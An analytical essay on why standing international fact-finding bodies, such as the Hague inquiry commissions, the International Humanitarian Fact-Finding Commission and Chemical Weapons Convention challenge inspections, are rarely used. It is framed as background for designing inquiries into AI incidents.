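# Why standing investigative bodies go unused, and what that means for AI incident inquiry

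## What a standing inquiry body is and how its use is counted

An international inquiry body is a group of people who establish the facts of an event that states dispute, such as who fired on a ship, whether a factory made a banned weapon, or how the people of a village died. Most are ad hoc, meaning that governments or an international organisation create them after the event and dissolve them once they have reported. A standing body exists in law before anything goes wrong. Its members may already hold office, or a treaty may only set out how to choose them. Either way, a government that suspects a violation knows where to take the matter.

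Treaties on the laws of war, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear material provide for standing inquiry procedures, but states have rarely or never used several of them. Other standing procedures, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute panels, handle many cases. This difference in use has begun to matter for artificial intelligence, as lawmakers and researchers work out who should investigate when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does.

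### Finding facts and judging liability

An inquiry body establishes what happened. Unlike a court, it does not decide which rule a party broke or what that party owes, and its findings normally bind nobody. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, a treaty from the Hague peace conferences, provides for both arbitration and inquiry. States that go to arbitration agree to submit to the award, whereas those that set up a commission of inquiry receive a statement of facts that "has in no way the character of an Award" and keep "entire freedom" to decide what to do about it.

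An inquiry starts from a particular event or accusation, while routine inspections do not require suspicion. For example, inspectors visit a declared nuclear plant on a regular schedule and compare the operator's records with what they find on site.

Questions of fact and law overlap in practice. Whether a captain had good reason to open fire, for example, depends partly on the rules. Becker (2023), in *Challenging Some Baseline Assumptions about the Evolution of International Commissions of Inquiry*, disputes the common account that inquiry bodies began as "pure" fact-finders and took up legal questions only after the Cold War, citing evidence that older commissions dealt with law too. The effect of the result distinguishes an inquiry from a court more reliably, because a judgment obliges the loser to act and an inquiry report does not.

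### The Hague commissions

In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour. A Spanish board and an American board investigated separately and reached different conclusions, and by April the two countries were at war. Delegates to the first Hague peace conference a year later still remembered the case clearly. The main advocate of international inquiry there was the Russian jurist Friedrich Martens. In Becker's summary, he argued that impartial findings could help governments settle a minor dispute, and that the time an investigation took would let tempers cool before anyone went to war over a false story.

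The delegates adopted a cautious version. The 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* has six articles on inquiry, which only recommend it, "as far as circumstances allow", for disputes over facts that involve "neither honour nor vital interests". The 1907 revision has 28, most of them about procedure. The Hague system was therefore a standing procedure for ad hoc inquiries. The rules were set in advance, and an office and staff at The Hague were available to serve as registry, but the commissioners came together for one incident at a time.

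*Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, a commentary from the First World War, describes nearly identical American treaties with France, Britain and Russia. The treaties, named after Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan, each provided for a commission of inquiry to which the two countries would bring their disputes.

### The stages of an inquiry

An inquiry can fail at any of six points, and the 1907 rules show what each one involves.

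The trigger is the act or event that legally starts the inquiry. Usually it is a request, made by a state or other party called the requester. Some systems instead have an automatic trigger, where a defined event, such as a fatal crash, starts the inquiry without a request. Under the Hague rules the only trigger was a "special agreement between the parties in dispute", which fixed the facts to examine and the commissioners' powers, so one government could not start an inquiry alone. For arbitration, the 1907 convention let a single government lodge an offer with the Hague office, which had to pass it on to the other side, but the articles on inquiry contain no similar provision.

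A gatekeeper is a body or official that can stop a requested inquiry before it starts, such as a council that votes on requests or a secretariat that may reject them as unfounded. The Hague system had no gatekeeper and hardly needed one, because either party could prevent an inquiry by declining to sign.

Consent means that the inspected party, the state or company whose conduct or site is in question, agrees to the investigation. A state can consent in advance, by a general declaration, or case by case, as at The Hague. Martens thought consent indispensable, but later practice has not treated it that way. Braverman, in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, counts 79 inquiry mandates from United Nations bodies since 1963, and the state under investigation expressly agreed to only five. Inquiry is possible without consent, though investigators may have to work from outside the country.

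Access is the investigators' ability to reach places, people and documents. Consent to an inquiry does not guarantee it. Under the 1907 rules, a commission needed separate permission from a state to visit a site on its territory. It could summon witnesses only through the government of the state they were in, and the parties promised to supply evidence only "as fully as they may think possible". A government could therefore sign the agreement and then withhold material from the commission without clearly breaking its word.

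Hague commissioners decided by majority and set out their findings in a report, which was valid even if a member refused to sign it. They read the report aloud at a public sitting, but the minutes and documents stayed secret unless the parties agreed to their publication.

The consequence comes last. It is whatever follows from the report, which may be compensation, sanctions, a prosecution, new safety rules or nothing. The Hague rules left this entirely to the parties.

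### Dogger Bank, 1904–05

The first Hague inquiry concerned an incident that could have started a war. On the night of 21–22 October 1904, a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, had received warnings of Japanese torpedo boats, and that evening a Russian transport that had fallen behind reported by wireless that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Another Russian division turned its searchlights on some British trawlers at the Dogger Bank fishing ground, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. Shortly afterwards, Rozhdestvensky's own division opened fire. In ten to twelve minutes it sank one trawler, damaged five more, killed two fishermen, wounded six and hit one of the fleet's own cruisers.

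France suggested an inquiry under the 1899 convention, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration recounts in *The Dogger Bank Case*. This was an act of good offices, which is a third party's non-binding help in easing a dispute. Britain and Russia accepted, and their agreement of 25 November, the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), provided for five commissioners. The two countries would each supply a senior naval officer, France and the United States would each choose another, and those four would pick the fifth. They picked an Austrian admiral. Britain and Russia split the commission's costs.

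They also went beyond the convention they were using by requiring the commission, in Article II of their agreement, to report where responsibility lay and the degree of blame. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident (2016)* uses this to argue that the Hague tradition was never pure fact-finding. It also claims that the commission had authority over punishment. Article II supports the argument on responsibility and blame, but it does not mention punishment.

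The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905, three months after the agreement. The American ambassador in London sent the text home in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905). All five commissioners agreed that the fishing boats had committed no hostile act. The majority found that no torpedo boats had been in the area, that the admiral was responsible for the firing and that opening fire was "not justifiable". The Russian commissioner dissented, maintaining that suspicious vessels had provoked the firing. The commissioners admitted that they lacked the evidence to decide some points, such as why the ships had kept firing to port. They ended by declaring that nothing in their findings discredited the admiral's military qualities or humanity.

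The report awarded no money, but Russia accepted it and paid Britain about $300,000. The Spectator (1905) judged the conclusion completely just. The report gave Britain the finding it wanted, and the report's last paragraph probably made the rest easier for Russia to accept.

The Dogger Bank commission could sit only because both governments wanted it to. The case is therefore good evidence that an inquiry can defuse a crisis, but weaker evidence that the procedure had much force of its own. A government that agrees to an inquiry has often already decided that it can accept the result. Disputes in which one side could not accept it never reach a commission, so they don't appear in the record as failures.

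### Why a count of invocations can mislead

The Permanent Court of Arbitration says in *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* that it has administered five commissions of inquiry since 1899. The most recent, in 1961–62, dealt with the *Red Crusader*, a British vessel arrested in Faroese waters. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* also has reports on the steamers *Tiger* (1918) and *Tubantia* (1922). The commissions seem neglected, with five inquiries in more than a century, usually about ships.

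However, the number of inquiries depends heavily on what one includes. Becker objects that textbooks that concentrate on the Hague commissions tend to pass over those of the League of Nations and the early United Nations, and some missions are hard to classify because they were partly diplomacy or long-term monitoring. Under a wider definition, the number still rises after the Cold War, but less dramatically.

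Even an accurate count does not show why a body is idle. At least five explanations are possible, and they have very different implications for the design of a new body.

An inquiry body may go unused because everyone is keeping the treaty it serves. Researchers can check this by looking for suspected violations in sources that do not depend on the body, such as government accusations, intelligence assessments, press investigations and the findings of other inquiries. For some bodies, this explanation is clearly wrong. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing panel for the laws of war, had no formal case until 2017, although many wars took place while it was idle.

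A body may also go unused because it deters violations. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, argue that independent tribunals make violations more likely to be detected and correctly labeled, which encourages states to comply in future. They write about courts, but their reasoning also applies to inquiry bodies if governments believe an inquiry might happen. Evidence for deterrence would be a fall in violations after the body's creation, fewer violations among states subject to it than among similar states outside it, or internal papers showing that officials dropped a plan for fear of investigation. A long list of known violations that nobody investigated counts against deterrence, because a government that has seen others escape inquiry has little reason to expect one itself.

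Disputes may settle before they reach a standing inquiry body. Guzman points out in a rational-choice analysis of such bodies that a tribunal is only one way to resolve a dispute, and diplomacy is another. An inquiry also has little to add if both governments already know the facts. The evidence of early settlement would be consultations, requests for clarification, withdrawn complaints and, most tellingly, concessions made soon after a threat to invoke the procedure. A body with this record is doing useful work that its caseload does not show.

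A body may also go unused when violations occur and an eligible requester knows of them, but nobody asks for an inquiry. Asking may invite retaliation, reveal intelligence sources or risk an inconclusive report that the accused state can present as an acquittal. The requester may also have a substitute that provides the same facts or pressure, such as an ad hoc inquiry or publishing its own intelligence. The typical sign of this case is that a government makes its accusation in public but never files it with the body set up to hear it.

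Finally, a gatekeeper or the inspected party may refuse requests. A register of requests and decisions would show these refusals but understate the problem, because governments sound each other out in private, and one that expects a refusal may not file a request at all. The register would not distinguish that government from one with no interest in an inquiry. Only diplomatic archives, or officials willing to talk afterwards, can separate the two.

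### The missing denominator

A fair measure of use compares inquiries with the occasions for them. Let *V* be the number of suspected violations that a body could lawfully take up, *R* the number of those that led to a request, and *I* the number that led to an inquiry. For a body that acts only on request, its rate of use is

*I / V* = (*R / V*) × (*I / R*).

The first factor on the right is the share of suspected violations that lead to a request, and the second is the share of requests that lead to an inquiry. Suppose one treaty has had two suspected violations, two requests and two inquiries, while another has had 200 suspected violations, 40 requests and 20 inquiries. The second treaty's body has opened ten times as many inquiries, but it has investigated only a tenth of the suspected violations, while the first has investigated all of them. Of the 180 suspected violations the second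 body did not investigate, 160 never led to a request and 20 led to requests that failed.

The denominator *V* is hard to establish. Suspicions are often partisan, some stay secret, and a single war can count as one alleged violation or thousands, depending on how it is divided. Deterrence lowers *V* itself, so its effect doesn't show in the ratio. Settled disputes should be counted separately, or they will look like neglected cases. The legal limits of a mandate also matter. If states had strictly applied the Hague exclusion of disputes involving "honour" and "vital interests", a commission could have taken every case open to it and still missed most of the dangerous ones. For most treaties the best available figure is a rough range, but that is enough to distinguish a body that had no occasion to act from one that went unused on dozens of occasions.

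The choice of cases can also distort the answer. Helfer and Slaughter accuse an earlier study of international courts of drawing its conclusions from a skewed sample. A survey of only idle inquiry bodies would have the same flaw, because any feature they shared would look like the cause of their idleness, even if busy bodies had it too. The comparison therefore has to include procedures that states use often. For each body or procedure, it has to establish at which stage a matter stopped after someone suspected a violation, and which rule or incentive stopped it or carried it through. This has become a practical question for AI, because developers disclosed a series of incidents involving their own systems in 2026 while governments were still deciding who must report such incidents, who may demand an investigation and whether a company can refuse one.

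## The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission is the only standing body set up specifically to investigate violations of the laws of war. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Their core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to which governments added a treaty on wars between states, Additional Protocol I, in 1977. Article 90 of that treaty provides for the Commission, but it could not be formed until twenty states had accepted its authority, which happened in November 1990. Its first members took office in 1991, and it became operational in 1992, when it adopted its rules of procedure.

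Condorelli (2001), in *La Commission internationale humanitaire d'établissement des faits*, noted that no state had ever asked the Commission to act. It has still not held a formal inquiry between warring parties. It has carried out two missions, in 2017 and 2024, both under its separate power to offer good offices, and lawyers disagree about whether that power covers such missions.

### From declaration to report

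To accept the Commission, a state that ratifies the Protocol has to make a separate declaration, at ratification or at any later time, and send it to the Swiss government, which keeps the treaty's records. The declaration recognises the Commission's competence in advance, "ipso facto and without special agreement", but only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation.

If both sides in a war have made the declaration, either can request an inquiry and the other has no right to refuse. In that case, any other state that has made the declaration can also request one, even if it has no part in the war, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2021). A request from an outside state has the advantage of looking less partisan, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International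 Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. The allegation must concern a grave breach (the Conventions' term for the worst violations) or another serious violation. Aid organisations can only urge a state to file a request, and the Commission cannot open an inquiry on its own initiative.

In all other situations, Article 90 requires consent for each inquiry. A party to the conflict may ask for an inquiry, and the Commission passes the allegation to the accused party and asks it to agree. If that party declines, there is no inquiry. The Commission has also said it would investigate civil wars on these terms, although the Protocol covers only wars between states.

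The states that have made the declaration elect the Commission's fifteen members for five-year terms. Members serve as individuals, and they have included judges, doctors, military officers, diplomats and law professors. A chamber of five members and two temporary members, one named by each side, normally conducts an inquiry. No citizen of a warring state may sit in the chamber. A state that has accepted the inquiry cannot block the chamber by refusing to name its member.

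The chamber invites both sides to present evidence and may gather its own, including at the site. It must show the parties everything it collects and let them comment. The requester advances the costs, and the accused party has to repay up to half. The Commission sends the parties a report with its findings and any recommendations, but it may publish the findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to.

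Article 90 improves on the Hague rules by letting states consent years before a dispute instead of negotiating an agreement after each incident. But it allows more secrecy, because the accused state can veto publication of the report.

### A war in which only one side has made the declaration

Suppose states A and B are at war and both belong to the Protocol, but only A has made the declaration accepting inquiries in advance. If A accuses B's army of shelling a hospital and asks for an inquiry, the Commission needs B's consent, and B can refuse.

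If B makes the accusation instead, the text of Article 90 suggests that A too may refuse an investigation. A's declaration applies only towards states that have accepted the same obligation, and B has not, so the case falls under the rule for "other situations". Braverman argues that B needs no further consent because A has already recognised the Commission. On that reading, B could have A's conduct investigated while refusing any investigation of its own, which the reciprocity condition exists to prevent.

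B could make the declaration during the war and then demand an inquiry into A, but A and every other declaring state could also demand an inquiry into B. A government will accept that only if it expects its own forces to look better than the enemy's.

A neutral state, C, has made the declaration and wants an inquiry. It cannot start one, because only a party to the conflict can make a case-by-case request. B's missing declaration therefore exempts both armies from compulsory inquiry and takes away outside states' right to request one.

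### Who has accepted, and one war where the route was open

The Practical Guide lists 76 states that recognised the Commission's competence in 2025. They include most of Europe, along with Japan, Brazil, Canada and Australia. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among them. China, France and the United States never recognised it, and Russia withdrew its recognition in 2019. Israel has not recognised it either.

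The Commission cannot start an inquiry, but it can write to governments to offer its help, and it has done so often since 2015. It made the first of these offers after an American air attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The United States acknowledged responsibility but declined the offer and relied on a military investigation, part of which it declassified. Syria did not accept an offer after attacks on schools and hospitals in 2016. According to the Practical Guide, the Commission received no reply to its offers to Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia in 2020 or to Yemen in 2021. None of these governments had made the declaration, so the Commission could only offer its help.

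Lack of consent adequately explains those cases, but not the war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine had made the declaration, and so had the Soviet Union, whose declaration Russia inherited. Braverman treats Russia as outside the system in 2017, but the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2019) shows that Russia's declaration remained in force until October 2019. Ukraine or any other declaring state could therefore have requested an inquiry without Russia's agreement for more than five years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia denied that it was fighting in eastern Ukraine, so the Commission would first have faced an argument about whether this was a war between states. That would have made an inquiry harder, but it did not prevent a request, and no state filed one.

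The clearest missed opportunity came on 25 November 2018, when Russian forces fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and captured them. On 4 December the Commission offered its services to both governments in identical letters, and according to the Practical Guide both refused. Ukraine refused even though it had a legal right to the inquiry. A few months later it took Russia to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which, unlike the Commission, could issue a binding order to release the ships and crews.

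### Luhansk, 2017

The Commission's first mission also took place in Ukraine, but at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) rather than a state. The OSCE, a regional security body whose 57 members include Russia and Ukraine, had unarmed monitors in the east of the country. On 23 April 2017 an explosion struck one of their armoured vehicles near the village of Pryshyb, in a rebel-held part of Luhansk province. It killed a paramedic and injured the two others on the patrol. Ukraine's security service opened a criminal investigation, and prosecutors treated the explosion as terrorism.

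The OSCE's secretary general, Lamberto Zannier, asked the Commission to investigate, and the two organisations signed a memorandum on 18 May. According to Braverman, Russia had not agreed to the mission. Ukraine was not a party to the memorandum. But the team worked on Ukrainian territory, so Azzarello and Niederhauser (2018), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, infer that Ukraine must have consented in some form.

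Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and the Commission's vice-president, led the team. He consulted Zannier and chose the other members from people the Commission had proposed, so neither warring side named an investigator. The team interviewed witnesses, studied documents, examined the vehicle and the site, and analysed the injuries. Some evidence had disappeared by the time the team reached Pryshyb.

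The investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine, probably laid only a day or two earlier. They doubted that the OSCE was the target, because its patrols seldom used the track, this one had chosen it at the last minute, and other traffic left little opportunity to plant a mine just ahead of the patrol. But it was common knowledge that civilians used the track all the time. Anyone who had recently laid anti-vehicle mines there had therefore violated the laws of war, because the mines would predictably hit whoever came along.

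The OSCE published an executive summary on 7 September 2017, four and a half months after the explosion. The full report went only to the secretary general and the Permanent Council, where the member states sit. The summary identified the weapon and the violation, but nobody was held responsible because the mandate excluded criminal responsibility.

Braverman credits the mission with easing tension between the OSCE, Russia and Ukraine, and with creating an opportunity for private talks about mines. The finding that nobody had targeted the monitors may well have helped the OSCE continue its patrols. The claim about talks is weaker, because Braverman worked from the executive summary and provides no record of the talks.

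### Russia's withdrawal, 2019

In October 2019 Russia informed Switzerland that it was withdrawing the Soviet declaration. In its *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry justified the decision by arguing that nobody had used the Commission for its intended purpose in almost thirty years and that most parties to the Protocol had never recognised it. Russia remained a party to the Protocol and left open the possibility of working with the Commission case by case.

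UNIAN's *Kremlin publishes law revoking Protocol Additional to 1949 Geneva Conventions* quotes two further complaints from the law that President Putin signed on 12 November. The first was that Russia contributed to the budget every year without having a member on the Commission. The second was that "unscrupulous states" were increasingly likely to abuse the Commission's powers for political purposes.

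These reasons are hard to reconcile, since a body that never acts costs its members a little money but poses no danger to them. The fear of abuse makes more sense if Moscow thought that someone might soon request an inquiry. By then the Commission had traced a fatal explosion to a Russian-made mine and offered to look into the Kerch Strait incident. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Because Russia had withdrawn, an inquiry into its conduct needed its consent when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Commission offered its services to both governments that March, and the Practical Guide records no answer from either.

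### The World Central Kitchen deaths, 2024

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones fired on three clearly marked vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen in the Gaza Strip, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. Within days the Commission offered its good offices to Australia, Canada, Palestine, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, the countries it identified as having lost citizens.

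Poland, whose citizen Damian Soból was among the dead, accepted on 11 April. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, and the Commission's president, Thilo Marauhn, signed a memorandum on 20 June. The Commission would establish the circumstances of the attack, according to the Polish Foreign Ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding between Polish Government and International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2024), and restate the applicable law. Poland was not a party to the war, and Israel, whose forces had fired, had neither requested nor consented to the mission.

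The Commission delivered a confidential report on 18 October 2024, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to the Government* (2025). Poland has confirmed that the report exists but has not released its findings. Polskie Radio's *Poland says Israel not cooperating in probe of Polish volunteer's death* (2025) reports that the Foreign Ministry was still citing diplomatic secrecy a year after receiving it. That month, the deputy foreign minister, Władysław Teofil Bartoszewski, said that Poland could not find out more because Israel would not cooperate. Polish prosecutors had opened their own case in April 2024, and neither Israel nor the United States had answered their requests for evidence.

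On 19 August 2026 Poland learned that the Israeli military authorities had discontinued their investigation. It summoned the Israeli ambassador the next day and, in its *MFA statement* (2026), demanded that Israel hand over the material Polish investigators had requested. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had jointly called the Israeli decision "shameful", and that World Central Kitchen had again demanded an independent investigation.

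An independent investigation had taken place, but the public could not read its report. The three governments that issued the joint statement had all received the Commission's offer in April 2024, and only Poland is known to have accepted. The quality of the mission is hard to judge without the report. The mission gave the Polish government an account of the attack that did not come from Israel and that it could use in private, but it produced no public finding that anyone could cite against the Israeli decision to close the case.

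### Do good offices require consent?

The Commission classed both missions as good offices and proceeded without the agreement of all the warring parties. Neither mission met the conditions for an Article 90 inquiry, because no state that was a party to either conflict had made a request. The OSCE was a regional organisation, and Poland was not a party to the war in Gaza.

Braverman argues that the Commission may lend its good offices to whoever accepts them, because the conditions in Article 90 on declarations and case-by-case consent apply only to inquiries. The article gives the Commission power to "enquire" into alleged violations and, in a separate clause, to "facilitate" renewed respect for the Conventions through its good offices. The paragraph on declarations refers to competence "to enquire", and the paragraph on case-by-case consent concerns the institution of "an enquiry".

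State practice gives this reading some support. The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on the Protocols every two years, and since 2004 these resolutions have covered the Commission's two functions in separate paragraphs. From 2018 they also noted the 2017 mission with approval. Braverman takes this as implicit endorsement. *Support for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC)*, a pledge from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent for states to sign, also describes inquiries and good offices as separate services.

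Braverman sets out most of the serious objections. One comes from Rule 28 of the Commission's own rules, which says that the Commission draws up a report "after each enquiry" and then considers whether to use its good offices. Good offices therefore follow an inquiry that has already met the consent conditions and do not replace it. Françoise Krill, a legal adviser at the ICRC, similarly argued in 1991 that the Commission could hardly restore respect for the law without first assessing the facts.

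The drafting history raises a further difficulty. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977, one group of states wanted compulsory inquiries, and another considered them an intolerable intrusion on sovereignty. They compromised on a system of optional declarations. The states that fought for the right to refuse an inquiry are unlikely to have intended that the Commission could investigate their armies without their consent by calling the work good offices.

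Azzarello and Niederhauser suggest that the Luhansk mission had a different legal basis because the Commission treated the OSCE's request as a case-by-case request under Article 90. In a 2015 report, the Commission had accepted that an international organisation could make such a request if it was a "concerned" party to the conflict. But according to an authoritative 1987 commentary, only states can make these requests. It is also doubtful that a monitoring mission is a party to a war, and the other parties would still have to consent.

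The verbs show that the Commission may offer help without everyone's consent, but not that this help may include an investigation, which is what both missions in effect were. The objection may not matter much in practice. Braverman points out that only the General Assembly, the Security Council, the International Court of Justice or a renegotiation of the Protocol could overrule the Commission, and none of them is likely to. The missions also impose little on a state that stays out, since it does not have to admit investigators, supply documents or pay a share of the costs. The good-offices route therefore lets the Commission start an inquiry without every state's consent, but investigators still need a state's consent to get access. Israel could not stop the Commission from reporting to Poland, but it could withhold its own evidence.

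### Why states have not asked

Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch lawyer and the Commission's president from 1997 to 2001, called it a "sleeping beauty". According to Braverman, many commissioners believe that the strict conditions for an inquiry were meant to ensure that the Commission never became operational.

The negotiations of the 1970s give this view some support, since the states that opposed compulsory inquiry obtained conditions that would keep them out of its reach. But other states at the conference wanted a body with real powers, so the drafters did not all share one intention. Commissioners also have an interest in blaming the treaty for their lack of work. And the conditions cannot explain why there was no inquiry in the years when Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the Commission. The treaty would have allowed one then, but no government wanted to start it.

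A possible requester's incentives explain more. A government that accuses its wartime enemy of atrocities usually wants the world to hear the accusation. Under Article 90 it would have to advance the costs of an investigation, expose its own forces to a counter-request and keep the result secret unless the enemy agreed to publish it. Charles Garraway, a former commissioner, has described the task as taking "some of the heat out of the propaganda wars". That is a worthy aim, but it requires a belligerent to give up propaganda it finds useful. An outside state risks a quarrel with the accused government and gains even less, because the report goes to the warring parties.

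Azzarello and Niederhauser give further reasons. States are reluctant to have violations exposed, and some may not know how the Commission differs from other investigators. The Commission belongs to neither the United Nations nor the Red Cross movement, which protects its independence but leaves it without the backing of a large organisation. Governments also need it less when UN commissions of inquiry or the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism are already investigating the same war and publishing their findings.

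Two attempts to reform the system have failed. In 2015 Switzerland and the ICRC proposed a new international mechanism to improve compliance with the laws of war, but states could not agree on it. The Practical Guide reports that states rejected the idea again at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in December 2019, two months after Russia's withdrawal. A more modest proposal at the conference, calling on states to recognise the existing Commission's competence, was left out of the final text after some governments objected. Its supporters, including 31 states and some national committees on humanitarian law, settled for a voluntary pledge.

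The Commission was still seeking a larger role at the end of 2026. The ICRC's *Fact-finding in the age of distrust* (2026), published on 26 November, argued that the Commission could help restore respect for the law when the facts of a war are in dispute. On 20 November, declaring states had met in Bern to elect new members. *Backed by 43 of 70 states* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that they gave a five-year seat to Nataliia Hendel, the first Ukrainian to serve on the Commission. The nationality rule barred Hendel from sitting in a chamber investigating the war in Ukraine.

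## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission needs consent that most warring governments have withheld. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping and using such weapons, largely removed that obstacle. Each member agrees in advance to accept challenge inspections and has no right to refuse one. These are short-notice inspections of a site where another member suspects a violation. Any member can request one, even if it has no stake in the matter, and the site can be a factory, a barracks or a laboratory that the government never declared. The treaty came into force in April 1997 and has 193 members, none of which has ever publicly requested a challenge inspection.

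The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors work for a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General, and an Executive Council of 41 member states makes many political decisions. The inspectors spend most of their time on routine visits to weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories that governments have declared. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, or more than 300 a year. A government that wanted to cheat would probably do so somewhere it had not declared, and challenge inspections are meant to reach such places. Mathews reports that in 1992, as negotiators were finishing the treaty, some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections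 a year in its early years.

### The request and the vote to stop it

The rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in a part of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop in Washington at which 28 experts from eight countries tested the rules on an invented case. The United States suspects that a state-owned industrial complex in a fictional republic is making chemical weapons, because an American doctor has met a worker who spoke of "gas warfare agents", an intercepted telephone call mentions a shortage of a nerve-agent ingredient, and infrared images show unusual activity at night.

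A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the Director-General and the members of the Council. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the provisions that may have been broken and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, but the treaty sets no standard of proof. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour and check that it is complete, but cannot reject it for weak evidence.

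The Council has until 7:45 that evening to stop the inspection. It can do so only if 31 of its 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The requester and the inspected state cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members have to vote against the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine abstain, stay away or support it. Preparations continue in the meantime. If the Council fails to meet within the 12 hours, the inspectors set out anyway.

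Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, calls this a "red light" formula. An ordinary approval vote would have required at least 21 governments to side with the requester against a fellow member within hours. Delegates who were absent or had no instructions from home would in effect have counted against the inspection, whereas under the red-light rule they count in its favour. Asada adds that the rule makes members debate whether the request is abusive instead of whether they support it. The drafters' reasons are less well documented than the rule's effect, but they probably wanted to prevent a suspected state from relying on friends or delay, while leaving a way to stop a plainly malicious request.

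The main check on misuse comes after the inspection, when the Council considers whether the requester abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

### From the airport to the site

The Director-General must name the requested site to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an international airport. Most other deadlines run from their arrival.

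By hour 12, the host government must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW does not trust this step, since a guilty government would be monitoring itself. By hour 24, the host must accept the perimeter that the requester drew around the site or propose another. The alternative must contain the whole requested area, so the host cannot exclude a suspicious building, but it can enlarge the perimeter to keep the inspectors at a distance or give them more ground to search.

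The host must bring the team to the edge of the site by hour 36, and the two sides can then argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's proposed boundary applies, but by hour 108 the host must give the inspectors access within the area the requester originally named. Including the 12 hours' notice, a government could have about five days to prepare.

The inspectors can work during this delay. Once they reach the perimeter, they take over monitoring the exits, and they may check departing vehicles other than personal cars. They may also collect air, soil and waste-water samples in a 50-metre band around the site. Asada cites experts who believe that traces of weapons production would survive in the reaction vessels after a thorough cleaning. Documents are easier to remove, because employees can take them out in their personal cars.

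Declared sites have a faster timetable. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and at a declared chemical factory it enters after a briefing of no more than three hours.

### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate over what they may see. Under managed access rules, the inspected state can shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, limit the inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose, or, in exceptional cases, admit only a single inspector to part of the site. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

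The host may also limit access to comply with its constitution. In the United States, officials would need a warrant if the owner of a private site refused entry. The treaty forbids governments from using these rights to conceal a violation, but Asada leaves open how well that clause would work.

The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. According to Tucker, the Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site in that time. To protect trade secrets, the team's instruments run software that hides part of the results. At the strictest setting, the software shows only whether a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list is present. The team's chemist then cannot tell which chemical the machine detected or whether the machine is working properly. A new agent that is on none of the treaty's lists would not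 show up, so the team would have to send samples to an outside laboratory.

The team files a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and shows the inspected state a draft of the final report within 20 days. In the report, the team has to assess the access and cooperation it received, so obstruction goes on record. Unlike the Fact-Finding Commission's reports, the final version goes to every member state.

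The Council then reviews the report and must "address" any concern about a violation. The vague verb reflects American pressure. According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the full conference of members rule on whether a state had broken the treaty.

### Accusations without requests

Several governments, including those of Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, have rehearsed challenge inspections. No member had requested a real one by the first review conference in 2003. Greengarden was still arguing for the first request in 2020, and none had become public as of 2026. Lack of suspicion does not explain this, because members have repeatedly accused each other in public.

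The United States alleged in 2000 that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. At the 2003 conference it said it believed that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and made some nerve agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself. A year earlier John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, had defended challenge inspections as a "fundamental component" of the treaty. The United States did not request one. It made public accusations and, in other cases at least, held private consultations, which it told the conference it had used on numerous occasions, "often with great success".

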